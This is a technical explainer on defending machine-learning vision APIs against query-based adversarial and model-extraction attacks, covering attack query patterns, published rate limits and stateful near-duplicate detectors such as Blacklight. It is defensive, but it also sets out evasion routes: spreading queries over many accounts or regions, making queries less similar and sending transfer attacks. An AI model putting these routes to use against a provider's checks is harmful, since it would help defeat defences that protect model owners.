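# Rate limits and detection of near-duplicate queries as defences against query-based attacks on machine-learning APIs

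## How query-based attacks work and why their queries look alike

In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a provider sells access to a trained model through an API, the interface that a customer's software uses to send requests and receive answers. A customer of an image classifier uploads a photograph and gets back a label, or several labels with confidence scores. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay on the provider's servers.

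Query-based attacks can work even when the model's weights are private. The attacker sends inputs to the model and uses the answers to choose the next inputs. Some attackers do this to copy the model (model extraction). Others want the model to make a mistake on an input they choose, and published attacks of that kind often use thousands of queries on a single image.

An API provider can set a rate limit, which caps the number of requests an account, project or region may make in a given time. It can also run a stateful detector, which stores earlier queries, or summaries of them, and compares each new query with them. Rate limits help only if an attack needs many queries, and detectors only if those queries are similar. Most well-known attacks meet both conditions because of how they search.

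### What the attacker is looking for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, a paper that proposes a stateful detector, state the attacker's goal exactly. The attacker starts from an ordinary image $x_0$ and sends a sequence of queries that ends in $x_n$. Write $f$ for the model, $t$ for the label the attacker wants and $\varepsilon$ for the bound on the change. The attack succeeds if

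$$f(x_n) = t \quad \text{and} \quad \|x_n - x_0\|_p < \varepsilon.$$

The subscript $p$ specifies how the size of a change is measured. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it is the straight-line distance over all pixel values together. A common choice is $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on a scale from 0 to 1, which lets every pixel value change by up to about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

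This is the targeted form of the attack. In the untargeted form, any wrong label counts as success, which makes the attack easier, often much easier. Some papers test one form and some the other, and this difference alone can make their query counts incomparable.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient, a list of how much the output would respond to a small change in each pixel value. A photograph from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so its gradient has 150,528 entries, and the attacker gets them all in one calculation. An attacker with only API access has to estimate them from the model's answers to queries.

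The difficulty of a query-based attack depends on what the API returns. A score-based attack uses the model's confidence scores. If the model gives "cat" a score of 0.91 for the current image and 0.90 after a small random change to all its pixels, the attacker learns that this direction lowers the score, and roughly how steeply. Averaging over several random directions gives a usable estimate of the gradient. The attacker uses this estimate to adjust the image, then repeats the process. The probes have to stay close to the current image because the gradient describes how the score changes only near that image.

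A decision-based attack uses only the final label. Around a typical photograph the label is the same everywhere nearby, so small probes reveal nothing. The attacker therefore works at the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the label flips. At a point $x_b$ on that surface, a common estimate of the direction that leads across it is

$$\hat{n} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \phi(x_b + \sigma u_k)\,u_k,$$

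where each $u_k$ is a random direction, $\sigma$ is a small step size, and $\phi$ is $+1$ if the model gives the label the attacker wants and $-1$ otherwise. Each query yields one bit, so $N$ has to be large. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, apply the same estimator to a compressed representation of the image, and they describe the label-only attacker's position as blind trial and error that takes thousands of attempts.

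The default attack settings in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) show how tightly the queries cluster. The paper uses the label-only version of NES, an attack that estimates gradients using natural evolution strategies. At each step, NES picks 4 points around the current image and sends 50 queries around each, 200 in total, to turn labels into a rough confidence score. The random offsets have a scale of about 0.001, which is a quarter of the gap between adjacent brightness levels in an 8-bit image file. Presumably the experiment fed unrounded pixel values directly into the model, because an API that accepts only ordinary image files would round away most of these differences.

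Other decision-based attacks choose their queries differently, but those queries are also close together. The Boundary attack starts from an image that already has the target label and alternates small steps along the boundary with small steps towards $x_0$. HopSkipJump first finds the boundary by binary search on the line between its current image and $x_0$, then uses random queries near that point to estimate which direction to move in, and repeats.

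Sources disagree on whether commercial APIs return scores or only labels. Khine and colleagues hold that they typically return only labels, while Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, report that computer vision endpoints frequently disclose scores for the top few classes, and cite the vendors api4ai and Clarifai. Chen and colleagues had named Clarifai in 2019 as a service that returned only the label. A provider knows which its own endpoint returns, and should read the query counts for the matching family of attacks.

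### How alike the queries are

Two queries are near-duplicates if they differ by less than a chosen threshold under a chosen measure of similarity. Chen and colleagues expect attacks to produce them because each step from one candidate image to the next is small and the attack samples many points around each candidate. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that the average $\ell_2$ distance between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between ordinary images, which they estimated from 2,000 random pairs. Random pairs overstate how much real customers' queries differ, because customers also resend failed uploads and submit neighbouring frames of a video.

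The similarity between queries is a strong regularity of known attack algorithms, but Li and colleagues overstate it when they call it an invariant of query-based attacks. They argue that an attacker who kept all queries dissimilar would contradict the success condition, but that condition only ties the last query to $x_0$ and puts no limit on the queries in between. Their claim nearly holds for score-based attacks. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 attacks, formalises a score-based attack as a search inside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$, where any two images lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. A decision-based attack starts far outside the ball, from an image that the model already misclassifies in the way the attacker wants, and closes in. Its queries resemble each other because its method of estimation needs close probes. An adaptive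 attacker, one who knows of the defence and changes the attack in response, can therefore try to make the queries less similar, with some loss of accuracy.

### How many queries an attack takes

The number of queries needed to attack an image has fallen sharply. According to *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for classifier robustness, the original Boundary attack took on the order of a million queries for one image. Later decision-based attacks needed tens of thousands and then a few thousand, and by 2021 two of them, SurFree and RayS, needed fewer than a thousand on ImageNet.

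Li and colleagues ran five targeted attacks, each with a perturbation budget of 0.05, against undefended models. They stopped each run at 100,000 queries. CIFAR-10, the smaller of the two datasets below, consists of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. ECO is a score-based attack that replaces gradient estimation with a discrete search.

| Attack | What the model returns | Median queries, CIFAR-10 | Median queries, ImageNet |
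|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | Scores | 760 | 3,066 |
| NES, query-limited | Scores | 1,961 | 10,213 |
| NES, label-only | Label | 6,447 | Fewer than half finished |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 957 | 12,625 |
| Boundary | Label | 2,076 | 69,509 |

On CIFAR-10, NES needs more than three times as many queries without scores as with them. The pattern is less consistent across algorithms. On the small images, HopSkipJump needed fewer queries with only labels than NES did with scores, although the two attacks measured distance differently ($\ell_2$ for HopSkipJump, $\ell_\infty$ for NES).

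These numbers are dated, and they were never very precise. Chen and colleagues also ran a targeted label-only NES attack on CIFAR-10 with the same $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, and report an average of 325,200 queries, about fifty times the median in the table. Averages are higher than medians when a few images need far more queries than the rest, and the two teams attacked different networks, perhaps with different settings. Still, such a large gap between two careful papers means that a single published count gives the order of magnitude at best.

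Recent query counts vary even more. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) includes results for the Square Attack, a score-based method that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. Against Inception-v3, an older ImageNet classifier, it succeeded on 99.6% of images with an average of 221 queries and a median of 31, though the hardest 5% of images took 2,779 on average. Against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the average was 204 and the median 102. The paper describes these counts as the queries required to fool the model, which suggests that any wrong label counted as a success.

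A median of 31 queries per attack should worry anyone who plans to rely on query monitoring. Chen and colleagues' detector compares each query with its 50 nearest predecessors, so it cannot raise an alarm until it has seen about 50 queries, by which point at least half of those attacks would be over.

Targeted attacks still take many queries. Panebianco and colleagues tried to get pictures of cats classified as "dog" by a ResNet that returned scores, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, twice the usual one. Their own attack, which they designed more to be hard to notice than to be fast, took a median of 8,125 queries. The Square Attack took fewer but failed on 13 of 150 images. For label-only attacks, Khine and colleagues still report their main image-quality result at 5,000 queries.

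A query count also means little without its distance bound. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) capped attacks on ImageNet models at about 500 queries. HopSkipJump succeeded on every image, but the changes were large. Against a ResNet-50 classifier, the average $\ell_\infty$ change was 0.54 for its $\ell_2$ version and 0.36 for its $\ell_\infty$ version. A change of 0.54 moves at least one pixel value by more than half the full range. The averages of almost exactly 500 queries reflect the cap, not how many queries the attack needs to get close to the original image.

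The same paper reports that the Square Attack succeeded on only 26% of images against a ViT-B within 500 queries, at a budget of 0.25. This is hard to reconcile with the other paper's result of 99.9% success with an average of 204 queries, at a budget of 0.05. Both papers use the attack as a baseline for their own methods, and differences in settings are the most likely explanation. Defenders should plan for the lower query count, since a real attacker can tune the attack's settings.

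Some of the variation in query counts comes from the images and models. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the decision boundary required more queries across many attacks, so an attacker who can choose the image will pick one near the boundary. They also found that models with smoother boundaries, such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

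### Attacks that send no preparatory queries

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses gradients from their own model $f'$ to find a small change that makes $f'$ misclassify an image, then sends the resulting adversarial example to the target $f$ with no preparatory queries. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to share mistakes, even when their architectures differ.

The provider sees a single request, which has no near-duplicate in the store and does not trigger a rate limit. Chen and colleagues say that their approach cannot detect such attacks, nor can any other defence that relies on query history.

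How much this matters depends on how often transfer attacks succeed. Chen and colleagues call them surprisingly effective, but Li and colleagues say their success rates are low, especially for targeted attacks and larger models. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better between models that share a training strategy, so a provider whose model closely follows a public training recipe is probably more exposed. The usual countermeasure is ensemble adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples made on several other models. Both detector papers propose combining it with query monitoring.

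Some attacks combine queries to the target with a model of the attacker's own. Zheng and colleagues report that score-based attacks guided by such a model are among those that need the fewest queries. Chistyakova and Pautov's attack queries the target mainly to train a small local imitation of it, starting from 300 images, and then uses the imitation to make candidates, which it tests on the target. It averaged about 488 queries on ImageNet, but most of the starting images are ordinary photographs, so monitoring has fewer near-duplicates to detect than that total suggests.

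### Speed, quantity and resemblance

A provider can control how fast queries arrive, how many it answers in total, and how it handles queries that resemble each other. These controls fail in different ways, although people often call all three "rate limiting".

A limit on speed delays an attack but doesn't make it less likely to succeed. At one query a second, the median HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet in the table above would take three and a half hours. A quota on total queries can stop an attack if it is lower than the number the attack needs, but a quota of a few thousand images would also shut out many paying customers. Both limits usually apply per account, so an attacker with many accounts (Sybil accounts) can send more queries than one account allows. Li and colleagues assume such an attacker. Chen and colleagues also let the attacker open new accounts but assume that each one takes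 some resource to open, such as a valid credit card or phone number.

Detection examines the content of queries, so it can in principle catch a slow attack, or one spread over a hundred accounts, if the store of earlier queries goes back far enough and covers all the accounts. It can also flag an innocent customer, which is a different kind of error from a rate limit delaying a busy one.

### Measuring a detector

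Five measures recur in the research, and papers can look impressive on one and poor on another. Li and colleagues use all of them:

- The attack detection rate is the share of attacks in which the detector raises at least one alarm before the attacker has a working adversarial example.
- Query coverage is the share of an attack's queries that the detector flags.
- Queries to detection is the average number of attack queries that arrive before the first alarm.
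- Attack success with the defence on is the share of attacks that still succeed when the provider acts on the alarms, for example by refusing to answer flagged queries.
- The false positive rate is the share of ordinary queries that the detector wrongly flags.

A detector can have a 100% detection rate yet flag only a small fraction of an attack's queries. For example, a detector that needs 50 queries before it can raise an alarm, and clears its memory after each alarm, will catch every long attack but flag only about one query in fifty. If each alarm closes an account and accounts are expensive, that may be enough. Against an attacker with plenty of accounts, it is close to useless, because the model has answered the other 49 queries. Chen and colleagues therefore count alarms per completed attack, which gives the number of accounts the attacker would lose.

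Even high coverage does not guarantee that a defence stops an attack. Coverage of 98% on an attack of 10,000 queries leaves 200 with a normal answer, and whether 200 answers suffice depends on the attack. The only way to find out is to run the attack with the defence switched on, and the result holds only up to the number of queries at which the test stopped. For example, the 0% success rates in *Blacklight* are for attackers who gave up after 100,000 queries.

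The false positive rate depends on what the researchers treated as ordinary traffic. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues had logs from a commercial API. Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. Li and colleagues measured their false positive rate on the test images of standard datasets.

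## Setting a rate limit on a vision API

A rate limit is much simpler than a detector. The provider counts each customer's requests and refuses or delays those above a cap, which is called throttling. It must choose how to count, what unit to count and whose requests to add together. The last two choices can each change the number of queries an attacker gets by a factor of ten or more. Google Cloud Vision, Microsoft's Azure Vision and Amazon Rekognition (part of Amazon Web Services, or AWS) all publish limits, which show how large providers have chosen.

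### Fixed windows and token buckets

With a fixed window, the provider keeps one counter per customer and resets it to zero at the start of every minute. Each request adds one. If the limit is 1,800 requests a minute, the provider refuses everything after the 1,800th request until the next minute begins.

Because the counter resets every minute, a customer can send twice the limit in a short burst. Suppose it sends nothing until 12:00:59 and then sends 1,800 requests in that one second. The counter resets at 12:01:00, and the customer sends another 1,800 in the next second. The provider has accepted 3,600 requests in two seconds, although neither minute went over the limit. That is 1,800 requests a second, 60 times the 30 a second the servers would receive if the customer spread its requests evenly. The burst also inconveniences the customer, which then has to wait 59 seconds before it can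 send anything else.

A token bucket handles bursts better. The provider gives each customer an imaginary bucket that holds at most $B$ tokens, and adds $r$ tokens a second until the bucket is full. Each request uses up one token, and the provider refuses requests that arrive when the bucket is empty. In practice the provider only needs to store the number of tokens $T$ and the time it last updated that number. When a request arrives $\Delta t$ seconds later, the provider computes

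$$T \leftarrow \min(B,\; T + r\,\Delta t)$$

and then subtracts one token if at least one is there.

Suppose the provider sets $r = 30$ tokens a second, to match 1,800 requests a minute, and $B = 60$ tokens. A customer with a full bucket who sends 100 requests at once gets 60 answers and 40 refusals. The bucket gains enough tokens for the other 40 in about 1.3 seconds. In any $t$ seconds, the customer can get at most $B + rt$ requests through. That is 1,860 in a minute and 120 in two seconds, compared with 3,600 in two seconds under the fixed window.

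The advantage depends on keeping the bucket small. With $B = 1{,}800$, a customer could again send 1,800 requests at once and 3,600 within a minute.

AWS uses token buckets of quite different sizes. A July 2024 version of its *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* gives an example from EC2, its service for renting virtual servers. Requests that only look up information draw on a bucket of 100 tokens that refills at 20 a second, so an empty bucket takes five seconds to fill. API Gateway, which companies put in front of their own APIs, has a much smaller bucket relative to its refill rate. According to AWS's *How do I increase and manage API Gateway throttling quotas?*, it allows 10,000 requests a second with a bucket of 5,000, or half a second's worth. A large bucket suits customers whose work arrives in bursts, such as a phone app that uploads a whole album, while a small one gives the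 servers a steadier load.

The choice of algorithm matters much less to a patient attacker, because with a limit of 1,800 requests a minute, either algorithm lets through about 2.6 million requests a day.

### Requests, images or computing time

A limit on requests is weak if one request can carry many images. Google Cloud accepts up to 16 images in an ordinary Vision request, so a limit of 1,800 requests a minute would by itself allow 28,800 images a minute. Google Cloud prevents this with a second quota for each type of analysis. The quota for label detection is also 1,800 a minute, but it counts images, so the 113th full batch in a minute would exceed it.

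For large jobs, Google Cloud offers an asynchronous method that accepts up to 2,000 images per request and returns the results later. Google publishes a limit of 8,000 images being processed at once with this method and queues any excess, so the customer sees a delay instead of an error.

DetectLabels, the Rekognition operation that names the objects in a picture, accepts one image at a time, so each request is one image. Azure Vision also accepts one image per call, but Microsoft counts "transactions". Under Microsoft's *Azure AI Vision pricing*, a single call that asks for tags, faces and adult content counts as three transactions. If the rate limit uses the same unit as the bill, a free customer with 20 transactions a minute could run all three analyses on only six images a minute.

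Images are the right unit for a limit meant to defend against query-based attacks, because the attacker gets another answer from the model for each image. Computing time is a better measure of the load on the servers. A provider can limit it by taking more tokens for requests that need more computation, or by giving those requests a separate bucket. EC2 has a separate bucket for its most demanding operations, which holds 50 tokens and refills at 5 a second. For some operations, it also counts the servers that a request affects and limits them with another bucket. The bucket for launching servers holds 1,000 tokens and refills at 2 a second, so a request to launch 250 servers uses a quarter of a full bucket.

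A rate limit based only on computing time could favour an attacker. Published ImageNet attacks use small images, often 224 × 224 pixels. If small images take less time to process, the attacker gets more queries from the same allowance than a customer who uploads full-size photographs.

### Whose requests to add together

Google Cloud counts requests per project, the unit in which a customer groups the resources for an application. All applications and IP addresses that use a project share its quota, so sending requests from another address doesn't raise the limit. Each project has its own quota, however, so ten projects would give a customer ten times the default limit. Google Cloud can restrict this by capping the number of projects a customer creates.

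A project's owner can set lower quotas for individual users. A company that builds its own product on Google Cloud Vision can use these quotas to stop one user from exhausting the allowance for everyone else.

AWS counts requests separately for each account, operation and region, so customers can combine the quotas of several regions. AWS's *Improve scalability for Amazon Rekognition stateless APIs using multiple regions* shows them how, by splitting DetectLabels calls evenly between Northern Virginia and Oregon, each with a quota of 50 calls a second. AWS engineers increased the number of simultaneous runs until Rekognition began to refuse requests. One region handled 70 runs without a refusal, and the two together handled 145.

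Seventy simultaneous runs could have stayed within AWS's quota of 50 requests a second, because a run that waits for each answer before sending the next request sends less than one request a second if answers take longer than a second. With an average wait of 1.4 seconds, 70 runs would send exactly 50 requests a second. The test is good evidence that a second region roughly doubles a customer's capacity, but it doesn't show how large a burst Rekognition allows.

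Microsoft limits requests to Azure Face, a separate service for analysing faces, at two levels. *Azure Face service quotas and limits* lists a limit of 10 transactions a second for each resource on the paid tiers and 200 a second across all resources in a region. A customer can get past the first limit by creating more resources, but 20 resources are enough to reach the regional limit.

A provider that wants its limit to hold back attackers should put an overall cap on whatever is hardest for them to multiply, usually the paying account, counted across all its projects and regions. Servers on different continents then have to share a running total. They can check it before every answer, which is slow, or update it every few seconds, which lets some excess requests through. Updating every few seconds is good enough for security, since a few hundred extra queries rarely decide whether an attack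 that needs thousands will succeed. The cap does not stop an attacker with many paying accounts.

### What a throttled customer sees

APIs usually respond to a request above the limit with the HTTP error code 429, "Too many requests", as Azure Vision and Azure Face do. Google Cloud's description of its Vision quotas gives no code and states only that the task fails in most cases.

According to AWS's *DetectLabels*, a Rekognition customer who exceeds the quota gets a ProvisionedThroughputExceededException with HTTP status 400. If Rekognition temporarily cannot process a request, the customer gets a ThrottlingException with status 500.

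Status 400 is an awkward choice for a rate-limit error, because codes in the 400s normally mean a problem with the request itself. AWS advises EC2 users to retry after throttling or a server error, but to correct the request after a client error. Software that checks only the status code could therefore mistake a rate-limit error from Rekognition for a bad image and not retry, so it has to check the error name too. A provider with a new API can avoid this confusion by returning 429 with a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait.

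A customer's software should wait longer after each failed request, for example one second, then two, then four. AWS recommends this for EC2, along with a maximum wait and a maximum number of retries. It also suggests adding jitter, a random variation in the delay, so that requests that failed at the same time aren't all retried at the same time.

The earlier example shows why jitter helps. If all 40 refused requests return one second later, the bucket holds only 30 tokens, so ten fail again. If each request instead waits a random time of up to two seconds, about 20 arrive each second, and the refill of 30 tokens a second covers nearly all of them.

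If a provider also runs a stateful detector, the detector should ignore requests that the provider refused before they reached the model. A retry is an exact copy of an earlier query, so throttling would otherwise create near-duplicates from ordinary customers.

### Published limits

The limits below are defaults for new customers, converted to a common unit. Google Cloud's figures are from August 2026.

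| Service | Default limit | Per minute | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision, label detection | 1,800 images a minute per project | 1,800 | August 2026 |
| Amazon Rekognition, DetectLabels, three largest quotas | 50 images a second per account and region | 3,000 | May 2026 |
| Amazon Rekognition, DetectLabels, other regions | 5 images a second per account and region | 300 | Undated |
| Azure Vision, free tier | 20 transactions a minute | 20 | May 2026 |
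| Azure Vision, S1 (paid) | 20 transactions a second | 1,200 | May 2026 |
| Azure Face, standard (paid) | 10 transactions a second | 600 | November 2025 |

AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* has two main groups of defaults for analysing images. One group allows 50 requests a second in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland and 5 elsewhere. The other allows 100 in those three regions and 25 elsewhere. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Amazon Rekognition Service Limits*, a third-party list from May 2026, puts DetectLabels at 50 and the face operations DetectFaces and CompareFaces at 100, so DetectLabels belongs to the lower group. The AWS load test also used a DetectLabels quota of 50 in both of its regions.

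Amazon's quotas are regional, so comparing its limit with Google's means little without naming the region. A customer who uses Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland together can send 150 images a second, or 9,000 a minute, which is five times the default for one Google Cloud project. A customer who uses only Frankfurt can send 300 a minute, a sixth of Google Cloud's default.

Microsoft's documentation gives a limit of 20 transactions a second for S1, the paid tier of Azure Vision, and 10 a second for Azure Face. The S1 figure comes from Microsoft's *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools API Frequently Asked Questions*. Microsoft's pricing page gives no rate for S1, though it confirms the free tier's limit of 20 transactions a minute. The pricing page calls the free tier F0, but the FAQ calls it "S0", which is the name of Azure Face's paid standard tier.

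Azure Vision's limits will apply only until Microsoft retires the Image Analysis API on 25 September 2028, after which calls to it will fail. The retirement notice dates from 23 October 2025, according to a repost by tokawa-ms (2025). Microsoft asked customers to have a plan for moving by 25 September 2026. Versions 1.0 to 3.1 have already gone out of support. Braintree's *Computer Vision retires in September* (2026), a consultancy's article based on Microsoft's lifecycle list, gives the date as 13 September 2026. Versions 3.2 and 4.0 remain until 2028.

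Microsoft doesn't offer a single replacement with equivalent limits. It recommends its Document Intelligence service for extracting text and SigLIP, a Google model that matches images with text, for some other uses. A company that runs SigLIP on its own servers and sells access to it would have to set its own rate limits.

The other two services are staying open. AWS is closing streaming video and bulk image analysis to new customers from 30 April 2026, according to its *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, but other features, including DetectLabels, are unaffected. In February 2026, Google Cloud listed only two retired parts of its Vision service: celebrity recognition and a version of text recognition that customers ran on their own machines. Both shut down in September 2025.

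### Purposes and increases

Google Cloud says its quotas are meant to ensure fairness between customers and protect against overload. AWS says it throttles EC2 to maintain performance and ensure fair use. AWS's *REL 1* (2020), part of its guidance on building reliable systems, adds that quotas stop customers from accidentally setting up more resources than they need and "protect services from abuse". Abuse could include attacks on a model, but the guidance covers cloud services in general and appears in a discussion of capacity. None of these statements mentions adversarial examples or model extraction, so the published limits should not be read as estimates of how many queries are safe.

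A Google Cloud customer can raise a quota in the console up to a set maximum. For anything higher, the customer has to give a reason, and Google Cloud approves or refuses the increase. The customer also needs to check that the request and image quotas match. For example, with a label quota of 28,800 images a minute and the default of 1,800 requests a minute, the customer would have to put 16 images in every request to use the full image quota.

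AWS customers can request a higher limit through the quota console or a support case, and AWS warns that an increase may take a couple of days. For Rekognition, each increase applies to one operation in one region. Azure Vision customers who want 50 transactions a second or more, at least two and a half times the S1 default, must file a support ticket with a "brief business justification".

Azure Face has the most detailed published criteria for raising a customer's rate limit. Microsoft considers whether the region has spare capacity, requires separate approval for certain uses, and expects the customer to be receiving 429 errors often. The last condition keeps customers from reserving more capacity than they use, but it gives no protection against an attacker, who can trigger these errors by sending requests too fast.

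A provider can also use the same process to improve security by asking what kinds of images the customer sends, whether they come from a video or repeated edits, and who the end users are. The answers will help if a detector later flags the account. These questions won't stop a determined liar, but they make it slower to obtain many large allowances.

Server capacity sets an upper bound on the rate limit. AWS advises providers to load-test any limit they plan to set or allow, and never to raise one beyond what they have tested. A provider starting from scratch can use its logs to choose starting values, basing $r$ on the rate that busy customers sustain and $B$ on the size of their ordinary bursts. It should then test the servers with many customers at their limits together, because servers that easily handle one customer at 30 images a second may not handle a thousand.

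### Why a limit cannot identify an attacker

A rate limiter tracks which account sent each request and when, but it doesn't compare the images. It therefore can't distinguish an online shop that labels 12,000 new product photographs overnight from an attacker who sends 12,625 variants of a single photograph, the median number for HopSkipJump on ImageNet in the tests by Li and colleagues. Both accounts send about the same number of images, and both can slow down and retry when they get a 429 response.

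A lower limit often hurts legitimate customers more than attackers. AWS's engineers give the example of a large event that uses computer vision to detect faces or objects, where traffic can rise suddenly and throttling would disrupt the service. An attacker can stay just below the limit for as long as the attack takes. A provider that treats frequent 429 errors as a sign of attack will therefore mostly find customers with badly written software or a sudden rush of users.

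Some attacks use too few queries for a rate limit to affect them. The Square Attack on Inception-v3 took a median of 31 queries, which would fit inside the example bucket of 60. That result comes from a laboratory model, and a commercial service may be harder to fool. But the attack needs confidence scores, and DetectLabels returns one with every label, to four decimal places in AWS's example.

Low limits for new and free accounts are easier to justify. Azure Vision's free tier gets a sixtieth of the S1 rate, which makes each free account much less useful to an attacker who wants speed. The provider can raise the limit once a customer has paid a few bills, though an attacker who is willing to pay can get the higher limit the same way. An honest customer with a large first job will have to wait or ask for an increase.

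## Building a detector of near-duplicate queries

Stateful Detection, Blacklight and PIHA are three published designs for a stateful detector. They differ mainly in how they summarise an image, which affects what they detect, how much memory they use and how fast they run.

### The parts of a detector

A stateful detector has five parts:

- a summary of each query, short enough to store and quick to compare
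- a store of summaries of earlier queries
- a similarity rule, which turns the new summary and the stored ones into a single score
- a threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alarm
- an action, such as refusing the query or closing the account

Providers need summaries of images because whole images take too long to compare. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one 224 × 224 image with a million earlier ones, using five threads on a six-core server. Those million images would also fill about 150 GB uncompressed. Chen and colleagues add that keeping customers' images for longer than necessary is a privacy risk.

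The detector has to delete old queries from its store at some point. Chen and colleagues consider keeping each query for a fixed time, such as 100 hours, or keeping a fixed number per account, such as the last 10,000. Blacklight clears its whole store every day or two.

A separate store of queries for each account is small, but it contains only that account's share of an attack. A store for all accounts combines these shares, but it also matches queries from unrelated customers, such as two shops that upload the same stock photograph.

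The detector also has to compare images that arrive together. For example, if a Google Cloud Vision request contained 16 near-duplicate images, a detector that compared them only with earlier requests would miss them. The same problem arises when two similar queries reach different servers at the same moment. A provider can avoid this problem by adding each summary to the store before the model answers.

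The main choice in the similarity rule is whether to use only the closest earlier query or average over several. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most detectors use the closest one, which can cause false alarms when two ordinary queries happen to look alike. Blacklight uses the closest query, while Stateful Detection averages over 50.

| Part | Stateful Detection | Blacklight |
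|---|---|---|
| Summary | 256 numbers from a neural network | 50 hashes |
| Store | One per account | One for all accounts |
| Similarity rule | Average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries | Most hashes shared with any one earlier query |
| Threshold | Distance that flags 0.1% of training images | More than 25 shared hashes |
| Action | Close the account | Refuse the query |

### Stateful Detection

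The simplest way to compare two images is to measure the $\ell_2$ distance between their pixel values. Chen and colleagues rejected this measure as too easy to fool. A slight rotation or shift leaves a picture looking the same but changes many of its pixel values. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by adding 0.05 to each of its 3,072 values moves it by $0.05 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 2.77$, which is more than half of 5.07, the alarm threshold for a version of their detector that used pixel distance.

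They instead trained an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, to give similar-looking images similar lists. They started with a small network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 76% accuracy, replaced its last layer with one that outputs the 256 numbers, and trained it further on pairs of images.

Half of the pairs were similar: a training image and a copy that the researchers had altered at random, for example by rotating, shifting, cropping or brightening it. The other half were two different training images. Write $E$ for the encoder, $(x_i, x_p)$ for a similar pair and $(x_j, x_n)$ for a different pair. Training minimised the contrastive loss

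$$L = \|E(x_i) - E(x_p)\|_2^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \|E(x_j) - E(x_n)\|_2^2\right).$$

The first term pulls similar images together, and the second pushes different images apart until the distance between them reaches $m$, where the term becomes zero. Chen and colleagues set $m = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. Suppose the encoder places a frog and its rotated copy at a distance of 1, and a frog and a lorry at a distance of 2. The first pair adds 1 to the loss and the second adds $10 - 4 = 6$, so training will mostly move the frog and the lorry apart.

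When a query $q$ arrives, the detector finds the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account, $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(50)}$, and computes the average distance

$$d(q) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \|E(q) - E(x_{(i)})\|_2.$$

The detector raises an alarm if $d(q)$ is below the threshold. A customer can send the same photograph twice without triggering an alarm because $d(q)$ is an average over 50 neighbours. One neighbour at distance zero lowers the average by only 2% if the other 49 are at ordinary distances.

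Chen and colleagues chose 50 neighbours after calculating, for different numbers of neighbours, the threshold that would flag 0.1% of the training images. A higher threshold is better for the defender because it forces attackers to keep their queries further apart. The threshold rose steeply up to about 50 neighbours and only slowly after that, and every extra neighbour delays the first possible alarm.

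After an alarm, the detector clears the account's store and the provider closes the account. Chen and colleagues suggest that the provider could wait for a random number of further queries before closing it, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the alarm.

They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with two unmodified targeted, label-only attacks, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The attacks continued after each alarm, as if the attacker had opened a new account, and both eventually succeeded every time.

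| Attack | Average queries | Average alarms | Queries per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES, label-only | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |

This detector can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, because it needs 50 stored queries and clears its store after each alarm. Both attacks therefore triggered an alarm almost every time one was possible.

This is a strong result, but the 6,377 alarms for NES are mostly due to the attack's length. A shorter attack triggers fewer alarms, however similar its queries are. In tests by Li and colleagues, HopSkipJump took a median of 957 queries on CIFAR-10, and an attack of that length could trigger at most 18 alarms.

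A provider would need an encoder that works on its own customers' images. Chen and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-10, partly because larger images would have made the experiments more expensive. Li and colleagues could compare the two detectors only on that dataset because no other encoder was available. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles might place all chest X-rays close together, so a hospital's ordinary queries would look like an attack. The provider must also keep the encoder secret, since an attacker with a copy could test queries against it.

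Stateful Detection was designed for APIs that return only labels. Chen and colleagues report that a modified NES attack using confidence scores can succeed against it. This is a serious limitation for services that return scores, such as Amazon Rekognition.

### How Blacklight makes a fingerprint

Blacklight needs no training. It reduces each image to a fingerprint of 50 hashes, and two images match if they share more than 25 of them.

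It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, which is called quantization. This affects only the detector's copy of the image, and the model still receives the original. For a pixel value $x$ on a scale from 0 to 255, the rounded value is

$$Q(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{(x + s) \bmod 255}{50} \right\rfloor,$$

where $s$ is a secret random offset that is different for each position in the image. The result is a whole number from 0 to 5. If $x = 120$ and $s = 37$, the sum is 157 and the rounded value is 3. If the next query changes $x$ to 122, the sum is 159 and the rounded value is still 3, so the fingerprint doesn't register the change. The offsets hide the points at which the rounded value changes. Li and colleagues added them in the 2022 version of Blacklight.

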